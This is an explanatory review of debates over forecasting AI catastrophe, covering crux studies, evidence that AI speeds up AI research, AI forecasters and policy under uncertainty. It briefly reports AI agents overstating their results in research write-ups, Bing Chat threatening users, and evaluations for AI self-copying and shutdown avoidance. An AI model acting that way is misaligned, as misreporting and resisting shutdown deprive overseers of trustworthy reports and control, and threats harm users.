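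| Question | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same question, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
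| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The two groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophe barely converged. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed this to how politicians and the public had reacted to GPT-4, not to anything a sceptic had said. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

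Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century. They disagreed mainly about how soon it would hold power over humanity and whether people would survive that. The sceptics took their base rate from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group took theirs from the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion did not settle this dispute, which is an example of what Yudkowsky described as reference class tennis. The sceptics also put less trust in arguments with many steps. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

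The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, because they wanted demonstrations rather than theory. The concerned group would worry less if there were no such finding by then, because AI would have improved for years without these abilities appearing.

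Otherwise, the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. For both groups, another informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since trusted colleagues usually have reasons for changing their minds, but it also means the groups could keep disagreeing for social reasons.

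### How to measure the value of a question

The institute scores cruxes by their *value of information*, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their belief. A question about a dramatic event can score low if the event is unlikely. Almost everyone would worry more if an AI system seized a nuclear arsenal, but few people expect that to happen by 2030, so the answer will probably change their beliefs little.

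In an example that Rosenberg and colleagues give, a concerned person starts with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The answer to a crux has a 20 percent chance of being yes, which would lower the estimate to 6.2 percent. A no would raise it to 29.7 percent. One standard way to value this question uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50 percent:

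*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

An estimate of 25 percent has an entropy of 0.811. After the answer, the entropy has a 20 percent chance of being 0.335 and an 80 percent chance of being 0.878, which averages 0.769. The question therefore removes about 5 percent of the person's uncertainty on average, whereas learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. For at least half the people in each group, the study found a question at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

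A separate measure, the *value of discrimination*, shows whether an answer would bring two people's views closer together. If they agree on how likely a yes is, and one of them will remain more worried than the other whatever the answer, the gap between them will on average be the same afterwards as it is today. For the gap to narrow on average, they usually have to disagree about how likely a yes is.

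Suppose a concerned person thinks there is an 80 percent chance that evaluators will find dangerous abilities by 2030, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 29 percent if they do and 9 percent if they don't. A sceptic thinks there is a 20 percent chance of that finding, and would put the risk at 3 percent if it happens and 0.5 percent if it doesn't. Their overall estimates are therefore 25 and 1 percent, a gap of 24 points. The gap would grow to 26 points if evaluators found the abilities, but shrink to 8.5 if they did not. The real crux about METR was much weaker, since it would be expected to narrow the median pair of participants' gap of 22.7 points by only 1.2.

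The Forecasting Research Institute also developed *conditional trees* to find better questions. An expert names an event that would change the chance of the final outcome, then considers what would matter most if that event happened, and if it didn't. Each answer starts a new branch with its own probabilities. One question was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would double every two years from 2023 to 2030. Another was whether anyone would shut down an AI system before 2050 because it had sought power.

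The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would change their forecasts of human extinction by AI. The average question with an answer due in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Eight people are a small sample, and the new questions may still change forecasts only slightly. But the result suggests that the most popular questions often have little to do with extinction.

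### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. Several groups investigated this in 2026.

The evidence from the spring was ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four had sped up, but apparently because of models that reason at length before answering, so the speed-up is not evidence that AI was doing the research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell. The strength of one new Anthropic model might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute.

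Epoch AI then tested whether AI could do a research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best result, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was only 15 percent of the human technique's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, according to the full report of the same name (Owen, 2026). The agents overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the technique, so their results are weaker evidence that they could invent one.

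*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) had reported something similar. AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who first worked on those questions rejected both results. AI does better on some other office and research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models scored 65 percent.

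*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind examined its own progress and found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

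The two statements could both be true, even though they sound contradictory. If improvements get harder to find, progress would slow without AI's help, so AI could be contributing a lot even if the rate stays steady. To measure that contribution, the company would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, and an index that only records what happened can't provide that estimate.

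### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a speed-up is METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the eleven-week investigation, in which METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They relied partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

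That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, so they may not show how much better AI has become at open-ended work.

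METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the explanation Todd had considered for the spring results, did not explain the increase. It was much less certain of its estimate that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff had no consensus.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so readers can't check most of the assessment. METR took no payment for the work, but one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised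 redactions.

Public data alone give a weaker impression of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at released models could see one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Companies' public statements can also lag behind what the companies know. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but in the private version of the same report it said it was plausible that the true factor was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share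 such data voluntarily, because of competition and the possible effects on regulation and their reputations.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could replace researchers, while METR estimated how much faster a company progresses when researchers use AI. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI. AI can help in this way long before it can choose a good research project and finish it alone. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may also differ in how much AI helps them, or in how they measure progress.

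Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling a company's progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' speed. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose better software and more training compute each used to supply half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must triple for total progress to double. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and experiments, which need compute. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, progress rises with the square root of labour speed, so labour must speed up ninefold to triple software progress. Cotra allows for improvements becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly tenfold.

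In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff said that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure, but both are uncertain. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Cotra's result depends heavily on the starting figure. If total progress is only 1.4 times as fast, her method gives a speed-up of about three times before the adjustment for harder improvements.

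### How one estimate moved the forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. The 1.7 estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

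The group then estimated when a *superhuman AI researcher*, its term for AI that can replace the best human ones, would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
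| Extend the growth in AI's contribution per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that better software alone can cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gives a later date if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in most of the other simulations. Moving to 2027 was a large change for the group, since even Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had previously given only a 50 percent chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

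The methods' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several use data from Anthropic and some start from METR's estimate. If METR's lowest plausible figure of 1.3 is right and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI's contribution is only 1.24. That would be within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

How far to revise the forecasts depends on how reliable METR's estimate is. Suppose a forecaster had given a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. If METR was five times as likely to report its result when the speed-up was that large as when it was smaller, the chance rises to 17 percent. If METR was 50 times as likely, the chance rises to 68 percent. Most of the evidence that would help outsiders choose between five and 50 is redacted. The forecasters could also reasonably conclude that their August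 model was wrong and that 4 percent had been too low. They looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion about what it was.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI might also help to test disputed claims by making the forecasts itself. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he now thinks AI's main advantage is speed, because it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents.

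In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (the news agency AFP, October 2026). De Neufville had warned in August that such contests were more like exhibitions than strict comparisons. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were statistically tied.

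These were mostly ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. A conditional tree needs forecasts of what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI was significantly worse at these when the institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

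Causal questions are harder still. Suppose half of all possible futures contain accident-prone AI and half contain safer AI. Governments pause AI development in 80 percent of the accident-prone futures but only 10 percent of the safer ones. A pause lowers the chance of a later accident from 60 to 40 percent in the accident-prone futures and from 10 to 5 percent in the safer ones. A correct conditional forecast would put the chance of an accident at 36 percent after a pause and 19 percent without one, because governments mostly pause when AI is dangerous. Someone who mistook this for a causal forecast would wrongly conclude that pauses make accidents more likely.

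A forecaster can reduce this problem by comparing futures that are alike in other ways, such as how accident-prone the AI is. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to work through but manageable for AI. Alexander says at least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. In the real world, nobody can run the same year both with and without a pause.

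The institute's answer is to use Freeciv, a free empire-building game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on many times from the same point. Suppose an empire survives 70 of 100 games after signing a peace treaty and 50 of 100 games without one. The treaty raises its chance of survival by about 20 percentage points, and researchers can compare that figure with an AI system's causal forecast. They can also score the system's ordinary and conditional forecasts of the same games to see how much accuracy it loses on each type. A system that confuses cause and correlation in the game probably can't be trusted on real policies, but even one that does well might fail outside the game, where the rules are unknown and can change.

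AI forecasters have also done badly at predicting the progress of AI itself. Alexander writes that they and the best human forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before it solved one. Repeated errors in the same direction are a reason not to rely on AI forecasters to predict when an intelligence explosion will begin. Some experts don't think these errors show a special problem with forecasting AI, and things that a good forecaster gives a 5 percent chance do sometimes happen.

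### What an early answer can't settle

How much a clear answer to one of these questions changes someone's final conclusion depends on their other assumptions. Suppose new evidence persuades two people to raise their estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030 from 20 to 60 percent. One thinks an explosion would carry a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, and the other thinks 0.2 percent. The first person's estimate of the overall risk from an explosion by 2030 rises from 8 to 24 percent, and the second person's rises from 0.04 to 0.12 percent. They still agree on how likely an explosion is, but the gap between their estimates of the overall risk has tripled.

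The participants in the 2023 study did not treat AI's near-term economic effects or its progress in many abilities as strong cruxes. The forecasts that people can score soonest, including most of those from the institute's larger panel, LEAP, may therefore do little to settle the dispute about catastrophe. Exploratory engineering could narrow the range of technologies AI might build, but it could not show what AI would do with them. The value of a crux also depends on people's predictions of how they will change their own minds, and nobody can check the accuracy of the 2023 predictions until the questions are resolved.

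Tests of whether AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and whether people can stop it, are more relevant to the gap between 40 and 0.2 percent. But researchers can run those tests only on existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares expect much more capable systems to behave differently, while Barnett and colleagues expect engineers to learn from the weaker ones, so the two sides would draw different conclusions from the same results.

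## Should untested conclusions guide policy, and in what form?

Governments have to make decisions about advanced AI before anyone can settle these disputes. They could ask experts how likely a catastrophe is and weigh the answer against the cost of prevention, wait for better evidence, or look for measures that would be useful whatever the probability is.

### The case against using probabilities

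Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to such estimates in academic work or in companies' own decisions. But they argue that a government that restricts people, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, has to explain why. In their view, a liberal democracy should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

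Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by induction, deduction or subjective judgement. Induction relies on similar past cases, and there are none for human extinction caused by AI. Deduction relies on a trustworthy model of how the world works. In their example, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Nobody has such a model of AI and society, so only subjective judgement is left, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

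They cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament as evidence. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, and their written reasons were mostly stories. In one story, AI accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

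A forecaster could instead point to a good record on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such a record is little evidence of whether someone overestimates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the first would get the better overall score.

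The conclusion that the exaggeration is undetectable is too strong, because the calculation behind it mixes rare events with common ones. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if the 1 percent estimates were right, there would be only a 5 percent chance of that. Researchers could therefore detect the exaggeration by asking only about rare events. But they would still have to assume that someone who exaggerates the risk of volcanic eruptions also exaggerates the risk from AI.

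The exact probability of extinction can matter a great deal. In a world of eight billion people, the expected death toll is 80 million if the probability is 1 percent, but 800,000 if it is 0.01 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that officials who reason this way will consider drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, because of a number that no method supports. If officials also count everyone who might ever be born, even a very small probability can outweigh every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite happiness is worth any finite sacrifice.

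Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies shouldn't have to be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who want to limit freedom carry the burden of proof, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

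### The case for stating them anyway

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that all policymakers rely on some view of the future, and that a number expresses it more clearly than a word like "negligible". Hickman works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute. People interpret words for probability very differently, so two officials could both call a catastrophe "very unlikely" without noticing that they disagree.

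One of Hickman's examples shows, partly by accident, that stating risks as numbers can reveal mistakes that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. A sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day at 1 percent. If that attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in 1,000. These figures contradict each other, because a 1 percent chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate.

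Hickman also argues that probabilities are useful for events without a clear reference class. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Within days, the forecasters' combined estimate was 34 percent. It was 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. One success is weak evidence of calibration, and the forecasters could follow troop movements and diplomacy day by day. Still, a government that had watched the estimate rise would have had a useful warning.

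Hickman also sees accountability as a benefit, since anyone can check who keeps being wrong about the near future of AI. This works for forecasts of AI's abilities, but it doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, because people with very different long-range views have done about equally well on short-range questions.

Even an accurate probability may not be enough for a government to decide what to do. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of asteroids. If everyone expects governments to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of a disaster is close to zero, but only because somebody will act. Forecasters can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody acts, but they can't do the same for AI, because people build it and making it controllable is part of making a good product. Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that knowing an event has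 a 20 percent chance of happening doesn't help officials much in judging whether a policy would change that chance. A policy that cuts a 5 percent risk to 1 percent does more good than one that cuts a 20 percent risk of the same disaster to 19 percent.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to show how much of an estimate rests on evidence. Lohn's example is a six-sided die. A player has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. Between one and four faces have a star, so the chance of rolling one is between 1/6 and 4/6. A player who had to give a single number might say 1/3, because one of the three faces seen has a star, but that would hide how little the player knows.

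Lohn calls the lower figure *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the higher one *Plausibility*, which is 100 percent minus the strength of the evidence against it. For AI, an expert would divide 100 percent among evidence for a catastrophe (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and the corresponding single probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*).

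The method can show what people disagree about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study, the concerned group and the sceptics began with estimates that differed by a factor of 250. Lohn shows that both groups could still consider the evidence for a catastrophe equally weak.

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
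| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

These divisions are hypothetical, because nobody asked the participants for them. If they were right, the groups would disagree only about the evidence that AI is safe and how much they don't know. Lohn therefore recommends that officials who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose rolling a star would cost the player $100. Insurance for $10 is worth buying on average if the chance of a star is above 10 percent. The chance is at least 17 percent, so the player should buy the insurance whatever is on the hidden faces. At $70 the insurance is not worth buying on average, because the chance is at most 67 percent. At $40 the player can't tell from the range whether to buy, and has to guess, decide how much to fear the worst case, or look at more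 faces. A star on one hidden face would raise the lower limit to 33 percent, and a blank would reduce the upper limit to 50 percent.

For AI, the range may be too wide to settle many policy questions. The concerned group's figures in the table run from 0.05 to 99.85 percent, which is a good reason to fund research but almost no help in deciding whether to restrict AI. Lohn suggests that high Plausibility figures might lead governments to act more aggressively. That would be a mistake if the figures were high only because nobody had looked for evidence against a catastrophe. Hansson's objection to mere possibility arguments applies here, since almost any unstudied disaster would get a high figure.

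The die is also simpler than AI because everyone knows it has six faces. Experts on AI would have to make up the percentages, and Lohn admits that these are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable". If two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe, their combined Belief could be from 3 to 32 percent in Lohn's examples, depending on what they meant by the remaining 85 and 80 percent and which formula the analyst uses. When experts conflict, the results may not be true limits on the probability. Given these problems, asking experts the extra questions is more useful than doing calculations with their answers.

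### Scarce attention

Some critics object to spending much time on the question. Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource, which speculation wastes by drawing attention away from technologies already changing people's lives.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a Zurich initiative on digitalisation, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings about AI remained highly concerned about its current problems, which counts against the idea that warnings of extinction make the public forget present harms. But Nordmann was mainly worried about how ethicists spend their time, and people who care about both problems may still have time to work on only one.

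AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that, at major AI conferences, papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumbered those on catastrophic loss of control by at least ten to one. If that is right, speculation had not taken over the field, though the ratio doesn't show how researchers should divide their effort.

### The dispute over "speculative risk"

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war, because the probability of nuclear war mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, and more observation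 is unlikely to settle it.

AI Futures Project took this as advice to give speculative risks low priority, though it acknowledged that the essay doesn't explicitly recommend this. It argues that the distinction fails because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. It adds that someone who knew the whole future would put each risk at either zero or 100 percent. The group accepts that AI is the harder case but calls this a difference of degree.

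It also argues that ignoring speculative risks would be dangerous even if the distinction held. In early March 2020 some people extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and expected a global pandemic. Others replied that the world rarely changes so fast and that the forecast relied on unproven assumptions. The group thinks that governments should have acted on their best guess and that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to "act as if you're certain that it's safe".

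That principle is right, but COVID is a favourable example because researchers could count cases and compare them with past epidemics, which they cannot do for extinction by AI. The group itself mentions the public panic over Halley's Comet in 1910 as a fear that came to nothing. The asteroid is a better guide to what to do about a speculative risk. Astronomers kept measuring its path, and nobody had to choose between ignoring it and launching a rocket. Governments have a strong reason to fund research that can show whether a risk is real, even if they are not yet ready to restrict anything.

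### Is waiting for evidence neutral?

Many people who oppose early restrictions ask for "evidence-based" policy instead. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and said policy must rest on empirical evidence. The same year Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, wrote that evidence of a risk should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both and argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect certain kinds of risk.

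One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and new kinds of disaster leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

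A government that acts only on observed harm would tend to ignore rare AI failures, even those that kill as many people on average as common ones. Suppose one kind of failure kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both kill 1,000 people a year on average. After ten years, regulators would have plenty of evidence about the first, but there would be a 99 percent chance that the second had never happened.

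Casper and colleagues also point to industries that called for more evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later said that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay". However, by 1965 doctors had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and tobacco companies were denying it, whereas much of the evidence about an AI catastrophe doesn't exist yet. The ozone layer is a closer comparison, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look. But the danger was real in all these cases, and a fair test would also include early warnings that proved wrong.

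A rule of acting early can also be biased. Sarma and colleagues note that premature regulation may favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research. Nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued, so these losses are much harder to see than a disaster that follows inaction. If officials consider only the worst outcome, they can justify almost any amount of spending on prevention.

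Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between limits on what developers may do with AI and rules about the procedures they follow. Banning a food ingredient is a limit, while requiring a nutrition label is a procedural rule. Although poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, it is also a reason to require measures that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

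Some of this work would be a burden, and companies might fear that the records will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and their answer seems fair. People on both sides of the larger dispute can accept such measures. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and so does the AI Futures Project.

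### Plans that don't need the forecast to be right

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, without trying to agree on exact probabilities. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan in this way, because such a conflict is plausible and would have serious consequences. The RAND report favours investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government experts who can test AI systems. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense mainly if transformative AI is coming soon, so a government that adopts them should say that it is assuming this.

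Different policies also need different evidence. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, so Sarma and colleagues want security measures to be based on what AI can do in tests. In jobs policy, governments can mostly respond to changes in wages and employment. But they have to create the programmes in advance, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years.

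The report also proposes triggers for reassessment. If AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help, or does more than half of AI research, officials should revise any plan that assumes slow progress. Sarma and colleagues do not want to tie these triggers to fixed responses, because it is hard to choose the right threshold in advance. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy dramatically. But a government that only has to reconsider its plans can still leave them unchanged.

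To plan under uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor favor *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to cope with unexpected developments. They reject *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can have powerful AI, because concentrating AI in a few companies could create single points of failure. The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI more widely always makes society more resilient. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that encouraging openly available AI could make an out-of-control superintelligence more likely. No policy on this question is clearly best in every future, so officials have to judge which danger is more likely.

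Triggers may also come too late. Suppose a government wants new rules in force before AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person a year, or 2,000 working hours, and needs two years to introduce them. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, the government must start when the horizon reaches about 186 hours. If it doubles every four months, the government must start at about 31 hours. If officials also learn about each advance six months late, the trigger falls to 11 hours, and the measurements for 2026 had already reached 12 hours.

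Some of the most important changes may also go unseen outside AI companies, which keep most records of their automated research private. People could disagree about whether AI had passed the 50 percent mark, for instance at a company where AI writes most of the code but people still steer most of the changes. For this trigger to work, officials would need an agreed measure and access to company records. Reporting rules like those Casper and colleagues propose could provide that access.

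Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of their recommended preparations won't be ready in time. They advise governments to start immediately with measures that take little time to carry out. But a government will act that urgently only if it thinks the short forecasts have a reasonable chance of being right, so even this kind of planning depends on a rough judgement of probability.
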